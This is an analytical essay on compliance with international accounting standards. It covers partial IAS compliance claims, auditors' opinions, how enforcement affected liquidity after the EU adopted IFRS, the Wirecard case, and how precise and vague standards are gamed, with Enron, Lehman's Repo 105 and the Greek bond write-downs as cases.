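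Companies could also defend a departure from a standard with a reason that was hard to test or irrelevant. Under IAS 27, a parent company had to include its subsidiaries' full accounts in its own. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) saw foreign companies include only their own share of a subsidiary's figures, on the grounds that the difference was immaterial. Others left subsidiaries out altogether and called this industry practice. The staff replied that this might well be industry practice, but it did not comply with IAS 27.

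### What the auditors signed

For more than a third of the companies in Cairns's second survey, the auditors gave no opinion on whether the accounts complied with IAS. Eleven companies, including BHP, claimed full compliance without an audit opinion to support it. Cairns writes in the UNCTAD volume that it is "tempting to conclude" that some audit firms stayed silent to avoid giving an opinion that criticised the accounts.

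Other auditors signed clean opinions on accounts that disclosed exceptions. Cairns found three such cases in his first survey, at Roche, Saint-Gobain and Valeo, and PricewaterhouseCoopers was auditor or joint auditor in all three. In his second survey he found two, at Erste Bank and SanoChemia, with different auditors.

In 2000, the travel company Kuoni put back on its books goodwill that it had charged to equity in 1995 and 1996, according to Cairns's magazine column *Audit*. The new policy complied with IAS 22, but Cairns took the correction as an admission that the accounts for 1997, 1998 and 1999 had not complied. KPMG had given a clean opinion on all three years' accounts.

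Auditors who objected risked upsetting a paying client and gained little, because no authority was likely to re-examine an opinion on IAS. The US SEC argued in *International Accounting Standards* (2000) that even good standards may not be properly applied unless managers and auditors do their jobs, and it wanted active regulatory oversight to support the standards.

### The ban on partial claims

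The IASC could not punish companies, but it could decide what counted as complying with its standards. In July 1997 it approved a revised IAS 1, which took effect for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 July 1998. The revised standard barred a company from describing its accounts as complying with IAS unless they met every requirement of every applicable standard and official interpretation.

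The text, as reprinted in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1725/2003* (2003), calls phrases such as "based on" IAS misleading. It lets a company depart from a requirement only in "extremely rare" cases, when following it would make the accounts misleading. The company must then name the standard, explain why following it would mislead, and show the effect on profit, assets and debts. It may not depart from a standard merely because another treatment would also be fair, or because national law requires something else. The IASC promised only to monitor departures that others brought to its attention.

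Most of the 1996 and 1998 accounts that Street and her co-authors studied were too early to be subject to the ban. Cairns's second survey covered some of the first accounts that were subject to it, and some companies were still making partial claims. Several French companies, including Saint-Gobain, LVMH and Lafarge, stopped mentioning IAS. Renault and Valeo still referred to IAS but followed them less fully than before. The ban was probably only part of the reason for the French retreat. Cairns attributes it to companies' dislike of the new standards on goodwill and presentation, the burden of new French requirements, and companies' wish to keep their options open before the European Union made IAS compulsory in 2005.

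A company that had admitted one awkward departure could now correct it, stop claiming compliance, or keep the claim and delete the admission. By the second survey, Roche complied fully and Saint-Gobain had dropped its claim. Nobody can count the companies that deleted the admission, because outsiders can't tell them from companies that comply. Any ban on partial claims has this weakness, because readers can easily enforce it against a company that admits its exceptions but not against one that hides them.

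The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's draft guidance, *Reporting on Compliance with International Financial Reporting Standards* (2002), notes that some companies had claimed compliance without meeting all the requirements. It says that an auditor who finds a material departure in such accounts should give a qualified or adverse opinion, and should not write that they are in "substantial compliance". If a company follows national standards but adds a misleading note about international ones, the draft suggests treating the note itself as a fault, with an opinion that the accounts are fair "except for the inclusion of the reference to compliance".

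The ban remains in force, as the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 1 Presentation of Financial Statements* confirms. But practice remained uneven after the standards stopped being voluntary. FM magazine's *Study by UK researchers shows inconsistency in IFRS application* (2013) reports that companies in different European countries differed in how well they met some disclosure requirements on impairment, the writing down of assets that have lost value.

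### Adopting the label

Companies on Germany's Neuer Markt, a stock-market segment for young growth companies, could use either IAS or American standards. Martin Glaum and Donna Street checked the disclosures of 100 companies using each set of standards for the year 2000. *Response to the SEC Release*, a 2007 letter by Hopkins, Botosan and colleagues on a committee of accounting academics, summarises the results. On average, the companies using IAS complied less well with their standards than those using American ones, even after Glaum and Street allowed for the type of auditor and for American listings.

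The companies using American standards also broke them to a considerable extent, although these standards are generally more detailed and had a strong enforcer in the United States, the SEC. Outside the SEC's reach, the extra detail seems to have improved compliance somewhat but not ensured it. The sample consisted of young, small firms, so established companies may have behaved differently.

Investors did not clearly reward one set of standards over the other. The committee also describes a study in which Christian Leuz compared Neuer Markt companies on measures such as the gap between buying and selling prices, which tends to widen when some traders know much more than others. He found no significant difference between companies using IAS and those using American standards. Holger Daske studied German companies from 1993 to 2002 and found no evidence that companies using either set raised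 equity capital more cheaply than companies that kept to German standards.

An average like this can hide differences between two kinds of company. In *Adopting a Label* (2013), Daske, Luzi Hail, Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi separated "serious" adopters of the international standards from "label" adopters, who made few real changes. Because they could not observe sincerity directly, they looked at whether a company's incentives to report well, its actual reporting or its wider environment had changed around the time it switched. Shares became easier to trade and capital became cheaper after serious adoptions, but not after label adoptions.

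Investors apparently did not take every claim at face value, and companies that merely adopted the label gained little in the market from it. This is more encouraging than the argument about easily made claims would suggest. But investors may have been responding to other changes at the companies that adopted the standards seriously, and those changes could have mattered without new standards. The study therefore does not show that investors could detect a breach of a particular standard. A company might also still want the label to satisfy a stock exchange or a lender.

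### Comply or explain

Corporate governance codes treat departures differently from the revised IAS 1. Since the early 1990s, listed companies in Britain have had to report whether they follow a national code on matters such as how many directors should be independent. Under this arrangement, called comply or explain, a company may depart from a provision if it publicly gives its reasons. Shareholders decide whether those reasons are good enough. Because departures are allowed, companies in theory have no need to hide them.

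*Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, examined how 245 non-financial companies used their freedom to depart from the code between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave a standard explanation from which shareholders could learn very little, and some gave no explanation.

A company that lets one person serve as both chair and chief executive might explain that its board considers the arrangement to be in shareholders' interests. That explanation would fit almost any company and any departure from the governance code. If the board instead said that the founder would hold both jobs until a new chief executive arrived in June, shareholders could judge the reason and check in July whether it had been true. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the British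 code, issued guidance asking companies to describe the circumstances and reasons for a departure, the risks it created, and when they expected to comply.

Empty explanations can persist because the shareholders who are supposed to judge them have little reason to make the effort. An investor with small stakes in several hundred companies would do all the work of studying one board's reasons and receive a tiny share of any benefit. Counting how many provisions each company follows is easier. If investors do that, a careful explanation earns a company no more credit than a stock phrase, and the company's safest choice is to comply on paper, even with provisions that do not suit it.

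### How much of this was honest judgement?

Companies that depart from a governance code are not always acting in bad faith. In a separate study of British companies, Arcot and Bruno found that those that departed from the code for good reasons performed better than those that complied with everything. This may be because good companies write better explanations, but the result is still evidence against treating every departure as a failure.

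Some of the accounting cases also have innocent explanations. Cairns says that many of his examples "may" break the standards, and that in several the effect may have been too small to matter. He considers one common error in accounting for deferred tax understandable, because the IASC had only recently revised the standard. Novartis and Stora Enso treated their mergers differently in the figures they prepared for American investors than in their IAS accounts, and he thought the most likely reason was the SEC's strict reading of IAS 22. These explanations don't excuse a company that listed its own exceptions and still claimed to comply after 1998, since the revised IAS 1 plainly ruled that out.

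Another problem with the academic studies is that they mostly score companies against checklists, which may overstate non-compliance. Suppose a researcher lists 75 required disclosures and finds 60 of them in a company's accounts, a score of 80%. If ten of the missing items concerned transactions that the company never had, the correct score is 60 out of 65, or 92%. An outsider often cannot tell which items applied, and few of the studies examine whether the missing information was material.

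Checklists also miss breaches. Glaum and Street examined only disclosure, not whether the companies had measured their assets, debts and profits properly. Street and Gray did examine measurement, but much of it depends on judgements that an outsider cannot repeat. To value its pension debts under IAS 19, for example, a company had to choose a discount rate based on the interest paid by high-quality corporate bonds. Cairns was surprised by how widely the assumptions varied among companies in the same country. He suspected that some were not applying the standard as intended, but could not tell which from the published accounts.

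## Does the standard or its enforcement change what companies report?

From 2005 the European Union (EU) required most listed companies to use IFRS in their group accounts, whether or not they had claimed to follow the standards before. The same regulation required member states to ensure compliance but let them choose how. Some countries set up a new enforcer or expanded the role of an existing one, and others changed very little. Researchers could therefore study whether a new standard improves reporting by itself or only when someone also starts checking compliance.

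### Good standards, weak incentives

Earlier research gave some reason to think that standards alone do little. *Incentives versus standards* (Ball, Robin and Wu, 2003) examined Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose accounting standards drew on British, American and international ones. Accountants widely thought these standards better than those of "code law" countries such as Germany and Japan, where the state writes the accounting rules.

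The study measured quality by how promptly a company's profits reflected changes in its fortunes, especially losses. Suppose a company learns that a factory it values at $80 million will never earn back more than $50 million. It can report the $30 million loss at once, or it can keep overvaluing the factory and record the loss at $3 million a year for ten years. Reporting in the four Asian markets was no better on this measure than under code law.

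*Accounting Abroad*, Chicago Booth's summary of Ray Ball's views, explains that auditors in the region had little reason to challenge managers because they worked within networks of family and personal ties and did not fear shareholder lawsuits. It adds that in China, companies with foreign shareholders prepared a second set of accounts under IAS, audited by one of the five largest international firms, but these were no better at showing losses. Ball wanted shareholders and lenders to be able to sue over misleading accounts, which would make the courts the enforcer. He doubted that the EU's switch would achieve much while European managers still had reasons to hide losses.

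Holthausen (2003), in *Testing the Relative Power of Accounting Standards Versus Incentives*, accepted that incentives and institutions shape accounts but saw problems with how the study interpreted "quality". Prompt reporting of losses is only one aspect of good accounts, and a company may be slow to report a loss without breaking any standard.

The Chicago article also cites the carmaker Daimler, which reported a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German rules and a loss of 1,839 million marks under American ones. Daimler had to apply the American rules when it listed in New York, and the listing also brought it under the SEC. Because the standard and the enforcer changed together, the difference can't be clearly attributed to the standard alone.

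### How to tell the two apart

To separate the effect of a standard from the effect of its enforcement, researchers need places where only one of the two changed and a measure that responds quickly enough to show which change it followed. Nobody could re-audit thousands of companies, so the main studies looked at market liquidity, meaning how cheaply and easily investors can trade a company's shares.

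If a dealer will buy a share at $99.50 and sell it at $100.50, the bid-ask spread is $1, or 1% of the price. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that other traders know more than they do, so better accounts can narrow it. Share prices can move as soon as investors hear that better accounts are coming, but the spread depends mostly on what traders know on the day they trade.

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) covered 26 countries and found that liquidity rose by 3% to 6% in the year companies had to adopt IFRS. The gains appeared only where legal enforcement was strong and companies had incentives to be transparent. Even companies that had already adopted IFRS by choice gained when it became compulsory, although their own standards had not changed. Daske and his colleagues warned against crediting the gains mainly to IFRS, because many countries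 had tightened enforcement at the same time.

Two of them tested that suspicion with a new co-author in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013). They asked securities regulators and technical partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers whether and when each country had substantively changed its enforcement. They combined the answers with more than 600,000 quarterly observations of companies in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009.

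Because companies' financial years end at different times, the study could better separate the effect of IFRS from that of other new laws. A company whose financial year ended in December 2005 had its first compulsory IFRS accounts at the start of 2006, while one in the same country with a June year-end had them six months later. A new insider trading law that made all of the country's shares easier to trade that winter would affect both companies, but IFRS would affect only the first. The EU was introducing several such laws in those years, and the gains remained when the study allowed for them.

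In simplified form, the main comparison estimated

*L* = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*C* + controls

Here *L* is the logarithm of a measure of how hard the shares are to trade. *A* switches from 0 to 1 when IFRS becomes compulsory for a company in a country that introduced new enforcement at the same time. *B* does the same for companies in the rest of the EU, and *C* for companies outside the EU. The controls cover the company's size, how often its shares change hands, how much their price varies, and differences between countries, industries and quarters. If IFRS had improved liquidity by itself, the coefficients on *A*, *B* and *C* should all have been negative.

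Only *b*₁ clearly was. Its two main estimates were −0.195 and −0.259, which correspond to liquidity gains of 18% and 23%. This result came from five countries, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Norway, the last of which follows EU market rules without being a member. Further tests covered companies and countries for which the standard and its enforcement had not changed at the same time.

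| Companies | Standard | Enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IFRS users in the five countries | Mostly new | New | Up 18–23% |
| IFRS users in the rest of the EU | Mostly new | Little change | No clear change |
| IFRS users outside the EU | Mostly new | Little change | No clear change |
| Earlier voluntary IFRS users in the five countries | Same | New | Up about as much as for first-time users |
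| Earlier voluntary IFRS users in the rest of the EU | Same | Little change | No clear change |
| IFRS countries that changed enforcement at another time, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | Same | New | Up about 16% |
| Companies in Japan, which had not adopted IFRS | Same | New | Up about 15% |

Investors in the average company in the five countries saved between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs, depending on how the study measured those costs. For the median company, the saving was between $110,000 and $290,000.

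A strong legal system does not explain the pattern. Australia also adopted IFRS and had long enforced its accounting standards in much the same way as Britain, but it did not change its enforcement, and its companies showed no significant gain in liquidity. Among the five countries, liquidity generally rose more, rather than less, where the old national standards had been closer to IFRS, although five countries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

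### What the new enforcers did

Enforcement in these countries was fairly modest. For years, Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel acted only on complaints and press reports. By April 2005 it was selecting accounts by risk and at random, and it then reviewed 200 to 300 reports a year, or about 15% of listed companies. Its most common sanction was to demand a correction in future accounts, which companies generally made voluntarily. The Dutch authority reviewed about 30 companies a year at first, and the Norwegian one about 35 in 2006, roughly a tenth of listed companies in each country. Hong Kong's regulator received six complaints in the year before it began choosing accounts for itself, and it reviewed 129 sets of accounts in 2009.

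In the condition for compliance, the chance of examination *p* rose from near zero to perhaps 0.1 or 0.15 a year, while the formal penalty *F* usually stayed small. If enforcement caused the gains, fines can't have been the main reason. Companies may instead have wanted to avoid correcting their accounts in public, or auditors may have become stricter once someone might check their work.

The countries also changed other things. Germany tightened its regulation of auditors in 2005, and Japan's reforms, which followed a series of corporate scandals, also covered auditors. Christensen and colleagues therefore caution that the gains cannot simply be credited to enforcement either. They also admit that they had to use some judgement in deciding which changes in enforcement were "substantive". For example, they left Denmark out of the main group because it had already reviewed accounts proactively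 before it strengthened enforcement in 2005.

### Did the standard contribute anything?

Barth and Israeli (2013) interpret the evidence rather differently in the same journal issue. In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, they argue that IFRS and enforcement both improved liquidity, that the largest gains came when a country introduced them together, and that both are necessary.

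Some of the original figures suggest that IFRS may contribute to the effect of enforcement. Christensen and colleagues found no detectable effect from IFRS alone and a clear effect from enforcement alone. Combining the two further improved the bid-ask spread, but produced no detectable further gain on a broader index of liquidity. Companies that did not have to adopt IFRS also showed no gain when enforcement changed. The study explains this with anecdotal evidence that the new enforcers did not target such companies, but the same result would be expected if enforcement needs IFRS in order to work.

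An earlier draft was also less one-sided. Christensen and colleagues summarised it for a Harvard Law School forum, where they discussed EU countries that adopted IFRS and changed enforcement at different times. They wrote that the whole gain in bid-ask spreads there came from enforcement, but that IFRS and enforcement each had a modest effect on the number of days without a price change.

Japan is the main evidence against Barth and Israeli's claim that IFRS and enforcement are both necessary, because its shares became easier to trade under Japanese standards, which analysts generally considered worse than IFRS. But this evidence is weak because it comes from one country that introduced a broad package of reforms. The claim could also hold in a weaker form, if IFRS made enforcement more effective without being essential to it.

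Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, later re-examined the evidence and made a stronger case for the standard. They first reproduced the original pattern with their own data. They then tested whether the average effect hid gains among companies whose shares were hard to trade. Investors tend to know least about such companies, so better accounts could help them most. To find out, they estimated the effect separately for companies with low and high trading costs. They also kept to the years 2005 to 2007, partly to avoid comparing early and late adopters, which economists have since criticised as open to bias.

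In this analysis, companies at the 90th percentile of trading costs gained about three times as much from IFRS as those at the 10th. Companies also gained in EU countries that had not changed enforcement, including those with weaker regulators. Outside the EU, the evidence was limited. In countries with weak regulation, liquidity improved somewhat for companies whose shares had been hardest to trade and worsened for those whose shares had been easiest to trade.

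The new result assumes that nothing else changed for IFRS users, but not for other companies in their country, in the quarter of their first IFRS report. Closer scrutiny of IFRS accounts would be such a change, and EU law had required every member state to provide some. Bonsall and colleagues accept that gradual improvements in enforcement could explain the gains in countries with strong regulators, so they rely on the countries with weaker ones, where such improvements were less likely. Their argument is reasonable, but the paper is still a working paper, and the near absence of gains outside the EU is hard to explain if IFRS alone produces them.

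The three studies support the role of enforcement better than they support the claim that IFRS did nothing. All three find gains where a country both adopted IFRS and changed its enforcement. They disagree about what IFRS would have done by itself, and none tests what would happen without standards. European companies already had national standards before 2005, and those of Britain, the Netherlands and Norway were often close to IFRS. Even if replacing one decent standard with another made little difference, that wouldn't show that companies would report just as well with none.

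### Germany's private panel

Germany gave the job of checking accounts to a private organisation, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, which began work in 2005. The panel had no official powers, and listed companies cooperated with it voluntarily. A company that refused could expect the financial regulator, BaFin, to take over the examination. BaFin could also act against companies that had broken the standards.

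In each of its first two years, the panel reviewed about 130 companies, or 15% of those listed in Germany, and found errors in roughly a third of them. This suggests that companies were making many mistakes that their auditors had not stopped. However, the error rate does not represent German accounts in general if, as in later years, the panel chose some companies because they looked risky.

The main sanction was to make the error public. Christensen and colleagues report, citing a 2012 study by Ernstberger, Hitz and Stich, that these announcements led to significant market reactions. They do not give the size of the reactions, and "significant" in such research often means only that a reaction was too large to put down to chance. Still, if investors mark a company down when a panel announces an error, the panel can make errors costly even if it cannot impose fines. But it has to find the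 errors first, and companies are unlikely to volunteer those they want to hide.

### Wirecard

On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company and one of the 30 members of Germany's leading share index, the DAX, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Unlike the value of goodwill, which an accountant may have to judge, the existence of this money was a matter of fact that anyone who could get a genuine answer from the bank could have checked.

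The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, to review the German response. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) concluded that the panel and BaFin may have lacked the power to get information from auditors and other outsiders. German law required both bodies to notify the public prosecutor if they suspected a crime, but both thought they needed strong grounds first, and they would have needed that information to find them.

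BaFin's power to take over was also less useful than it looked. BaFin could step in only if it had substantial doubts about the panel's examination, but it neither requested nor received enough precise information to judge the panel's work. Confidentiality rules sometimes got in the way too. The two bodies did not agree on what each should do about suspected fraud.

The panel's powers were weak, and it also used them poorly. When it examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts, it paid too little attention to important items such as money owed by customers, and it did not pursue allegations from whistle-blowers and the press thoroughly enough. It did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 despite further allegations in the international media, and BaFin did not ask it to during those years. In early 2019, journalists questioned whether some of the revenue Wirecard said it earned through outside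 partners existed. The panel and BaFin did not extend their examination to that business until October.

ESMA found that both bodies had enough skilled staff, so a larger budget would not obviously have helped. At BaFin, the team that enforced accounting standards missed relevant press articles, even when Wirecard's share price fell sharply after they appeared. Some members of another BaFin team, which supplied information for supervising accounts, had traded Wirecard shares. ESMA's reviewers knew the outcome and acknowledged the risk of hindsight, but several of these lapses would have been failures even if Wirecard had been honest.

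Wirecard also makes the liquidity studies harder to interpret, because Germany was one of the five countries where trading became easier. Liquidity depends on what investors believe about a company's accounts. They may trade its shares more readily if they think somebody has checked the accounts, even if the check was poor. One fraud doesn't overturn an average over hundreds of companies, but higher liquidity doesn't prove that the accounts became more accurate.

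Germany responded by abolishing the two-tier system. Under the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, BaFin took over examining company accounts in January 2022, with wider powers to demand information from outsiders and to search premises. Those powers should make it easier to establish whether money is in a bank account, but they help less with judgements such as the discount rate for a pension debt.

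## How is a vague standard gamed, and are precise rules gamed less?

Under a precise rule, a company that wants to show less debt changes the deal, for instance by cutting two months off a lease. If the standard is vague, the company can instead leave the lease alone and conclude that the owner has kept enough of the risks for the lease not to count as debt. Changing the deal takes lawyers and a willing counterparty, and it produces a contract that an inspector could read later. Interpreting the standard favorably may take only a memo.

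In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described "creative compliance", in which people use the wording of the law to escape its purpose without clearly breaking it. One of their main examples was British companies that kept debts off their balance sheets. They argued that precise rules make this easy because advisers can see exactly what to design around, but they doubted that broad principles would stop it. Companies want to know where they stand, so they press for guidance on what a principle means, and every answer gives their advisers something new to design around.

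Tax has the same problem, where the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion is hard to find. Cornut St-Pierre's *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* describes campaigners who try to make the argument about morality, because the law seems unable or unwilling to settle it.

### What auditors let through

Outsiders rarely hear about an attempt that an auditor stopped, so the best figures come from auditors. In a survey published in 2002, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 audit managers and partners to describe clients' attempts to manage earnings by pushing reported profit towards the figure management wanted. The auditors described 515 attempts and had made the client correct 44% of them.

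*Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) breaks the results down by type of standard and technique. A standard counted as precise if it used a numerical threshold or expressly allowed or banned the treatment. An attempt counted as structured if the client changed the timing or nature of a contract, transaction or activity, instead of relying on a judgement or estimate.

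| Standard | Client's technique | Attempts | Auditor required a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Judgement or estimate | 292 | 39% |
| Vague | Structured transaction | 21 | 33% |
| Precise | Judgement or estimate | 156 | 62% |
| Precise | Structured transaction | 46 | 15% |

Clients used structured transactions in 23% of the attempts under precise standards and 7% of those under vague ones. Restructuring a deal costs money, and under a vague standard the client can't be sure the auditor will accept the result. Under a precise standard, the auditors usually accepted it. They were reluctant to argue about substance once a client had met the stated criteria, even if the standard warned that the criteria did not apply in every case.

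Precise rules worked much better against clients who had not planned around them. Auditors often said that these clients seemed not to know the rule. Precise rules may also have helped auditors win the argument, since 93 audit partners in another survey that Nelson reviews said that unambiguous standards strengthened their position in negotiations.

Across both techniques, auditors corrected 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under vague ones, so by this measure clients gamed precise rules less successfully. However, the survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed, remembered and were willing to describe, and a deal that is built well enough may escape notice. The survey also can't show how often clients tried, because nobody knows how many decisions they made honestly under each kind of standard.

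Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, breaks down why auditors let attempts pass. In 21% of all attempts, the auditor believed the client had shown that it complied. In another 17%, the auditor had access to the client's records and had noticed the problem, but lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. The remaining 18% that passed did so for other reasons, usually because the amount was too small to matter. Auditors were more likely to insist on a correction when the amount was large, and also when the client was small, which is harder to defend.

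Making the standard stricter does not always help, because people can interpret the evidence in their own favor. Nelson describes an experiment by Cuccia and colleagues in which professional tax preparers worked under either a lenient or a demanding standard. Those under the demanding standard interpreted the facts more generously and took positions just as aggressive as those under the lenient one. This does not have to be deliberate. In another experiment, audit partners who needed to keep a client because they had quoted a low first fee to win it were more likely to see the evidence as showing that the client would survive.

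### Deals built around a number

After Statement 13 set the American lease thresholds, companies that had relied heavily on capital leases reported significantly fewer of them and more operating leases. This finding comes from a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas, which Hunter, Rose and colleagues cite in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*.

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, used a 3% threshold in American accounting practice at the time. It set up separate entities that borrowed money and held assets. Enron could leave such an entity and its debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in at-risk equity worth at least 3% of its assets. The other 97% could be debt.

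In 1997, Enron's managers created an entity called Chewco to buy an outside investor's share of an Enron partnership for $383 million. Chewco needed outside equity of about 3% of that price, or $11.5 million. According to the Powers report (2002), an investigation that Enron's board commissioned, Barclays Bank supplied most of this through loans drafted to look like equity. But Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, so that part was not at risk. This left less than $5 million of equity at risk, or about 1.3% of the assets.

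Enron had therefore missed the threshold, and in November 2001 it conceded that both Chewco and the partnership belonged in its accounts. The correction cut its profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million in total and added $628 million to its debt at the end of 2000.

Because the 3% test was a number, investigators could show that Enron had broken it. Once they had the side agreement with Barclays, they could show by subtraction that the outside investor's stake was too small. If the test had been whether the stake was "substantial", Enron could have kept arguing that it complied. Critics nevertheless usually cite Enron as a case against rules. IAS Plus' *Principles versus rules* (2002), written while the facts were still emerging, warned that detailed rules can lead companies to concentrate on the letter of the law. The 3% test deserves this criticism, since an investor with so little at stake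 is unlikely to protect anyone.

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, built its deals around a number that was not strictly a rule. Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over bonds for cash and agree to buy them back a few days later. A repo is a loan secured on the bonds, so both the bonds and the debt normally stay on the bank's balance sheet. Under the American standard at the time, however, a bank could record a repo as a sale if it had given up effective control of the bonds. One sign that it had kept control was that the cash it received would cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them.

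The FASB's explanatory notes said that ordinary repos, in which the cash covers as much as 98% of the cost of replacing the bonds, fell clearly within this description. In a repo it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. The cash covered only about 95% of the replacement cost, so Lehman treated the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of the quarter, published a smaller balance sheet, and bought the bonds back soon afterwards.

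Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Repo 105 had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. This lowered its published ratio of net assets to equity from 13.9 to 12.1. Lim and Cheng (2016), in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, note that the parties in the Enron and Lehman lawsuits disputed both whether the accounting followed the standards and whether the standards required it to reflect economic substance.

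Repo 105 fits McBarnet and Whelan's prediction well. "Substantially all" is a principle, and the FASB offered the 98% figure only to illustrate it. Lehman treated the illustration as a boundary and designed a deal to fall on the other side of it. Relatedly, Nelson suspects that the international standards looked more principles-based than the American ones partly because they were newer and had gathered less guidance.

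### Two prices for the same bonds

In the summer of 2011, Greece was close to default, and European banks had to decide how much value their Greek government bonds had lost. BNP Paribas wrote its holdings down by 21% and Royal Bank of Scotland by 51%, although the bonds were largely the same and both banks were applying the same accounting standard, IAS 39.

The lower figure reflected a restructuring plan that the banks' own association had negotiated that July. Some banks estimated what they would receive under the plan and wrote the bonds down to that amount. Investors were paying far less than that for the bonds in the market. Banks that relied on their own models said the market had become too illiquid for its prices to be reliable. Their argument had some basis, since the standard allowed models when a market had dried up, and nobody could say in advance how little trading was too little.

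Hans Hoogervorst, chairman of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), disagreed. The Accountant reported that, in a letter to ESMA dated 4 August, he wrote that companies should have used current market prices for bonds classified as available for sale. He answered the point about illiquidity by saying that trading had decreased but "transactions are still taking place", according to Fox Business' *Banks criticized over level of Greek writedowns*. The IASB did not normally comment on how companies applied its standards. According to Jamaica Observer's *European banks criticised over Greek writedowns* (2011), he called the criticism an exceptional step, and the board had no power to make companies comply.

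A commentary on the finance website Proformative (2011) pointed out that the auditor PwC had apparently accepted a 51% write-down as reasonable at Commerzbank and one less than half that size at BNP Paribas. The commentator wanted Hoogervorst to write to the audit firms as well, because ESMA had no power to enforce the standards itself.

ESMA eventually interpreted the standard. ESMA's *Summary of Conclusions* (2011), the minutes of a 23 November board meeting, records an agreement to publish a statement on the subject two days later. The draft statement dealt with bonds that banks meant to hold to maturity, for which the standard used expected payments rather than market prices. It said that banks should have used the bonds' original interest rate to calculate losses in their interim accounts, whether or not they planned to join the July restructuring. Portugal's representative objected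 to the last part. The Accountant later reported that, of 23 institutions ESMA surveyed, two that had stayed out of the plan had recognised no loss.

The differences had mostly disappeared by the end of the year. IAS Plus' *ESMA publishes review of accounting for Greek sovereign debt* (2012) reports that ESMA found a good level of consistency in the losses that 42 institutions recorded for 2011, although many still disclosed too little about how they had valued the bonds. ESMA's statement may have helped, but by the time most banks finished those accounts, Greece and its creditors had also agreed on much heavier losses, which left little room for an optimistic estimate.

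Hunter and colleagues list IAS 39 among the more rules-based international standards, even though its application to Greek bonds is the usual example of what goes wrong with principles. The standard had a fairly clear rule about market prices and an exception that depended on judgement, and banks that wanted a smaller loss used the exception. So the amount of detail in a standard may matter less than whether the condition that decides when a rule applies is vague.

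### Executives who expect questions

The best evidence that vagueness can restrain companies comes from an experiment on the lease tests. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to classify a lease under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively by keeping the debt off the balance sheet. They also agreed with each other more, although critics often say that principles produce inconsistent accounts.

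Lim and Cheng describe the participants as nearly 100 executives based in the United States, who worried about second-guessing and about the costs that regulators and lawsuits could impose. This would explain the result. Under a 75% threshold, an executive can justify a lease covering 73% of a machine's life by citing the threshold. Under the vague standard, the executive may have to persuade an auditor, then a regulator, then perhaps a jury that 73% is not "the major part" of the machine's life. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, made the executives more cautious under the precise standard but made no detectable difference under the vague one, possibly because they were already being careful.

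Other experiments had similar results. Lim and Cheng cite one in which 97 auditors were more willing to resist aggressive lease accounting under a principles-based standard. In another, described by Hunter and colleagues, Peytcheva showed people a drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit and gave them a financial incentive to say rabbit. The type of guideline made no difference when the drawing was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people said rabbit under a principles-based guideline than under a rules-based one.

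Hunter and colleagues later repeated part of the lease experiment with 135 finance executives and accountants from the United States and Bangladesh. Each played the controller of a company that would just miss analysts' profit forecasts unless it kept a new lease off its balance sheet. The lease ran for seven years, with an option for an eighth. Participants first judged whether the eighth year was cheap enough to count as part of the lease, and then whether the lease was long enough to go on the balance sheet.

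The new element was the managers' pay. Half the participants read that the company's managers received shares they could sell at any time, and the other half read that the managers had to hold their shares for at least five years. Participants rated how they would classify the lease, from 1 (definitely off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely on it). With the vague standard, the average was 6.9 when managers could sell at once and 5.1 when they had to wait. With the precise standard, the average rose by 0.8, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

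The vague standard therefore restrained people only under short-term incentives. When pay depended on the long term, those using the vague standard were more likely than the others to hide the debt. Hunter and colleagues think that long-term incentives shifted people's attention from what regulators might say about this year's profit to keeping debt off the balance sheet for years to come, and that people then felt freer to use the latitude in the standard.

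In the original experiment, the effect came partly from fear of second-guessing by regulators and partly from concern for the economic substance of the lease. Hunter and colleagues found no sign that fear of regulators played a part in any version of their experiment. Concern for substance helped explain why people held back under the vague standard when incentives were short-term, but not when they were long-term. Both experiments relied on people's later accounts of their own motives, so the newer finding makes fear of regulators a less secure explanation but does not rule it out.

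Part of the effect may also come from the wording. Participants with the vague standard thought on average that "the major part" of an asset's life began at about 63%, so for many of them the standard was stricter than the 75% rule. The results held when Hunter and colleagues adjusted for this. The results were weaker when the comparison included only people who put the figure between 70% and 80%, but that left just 26 people with the vague standard.

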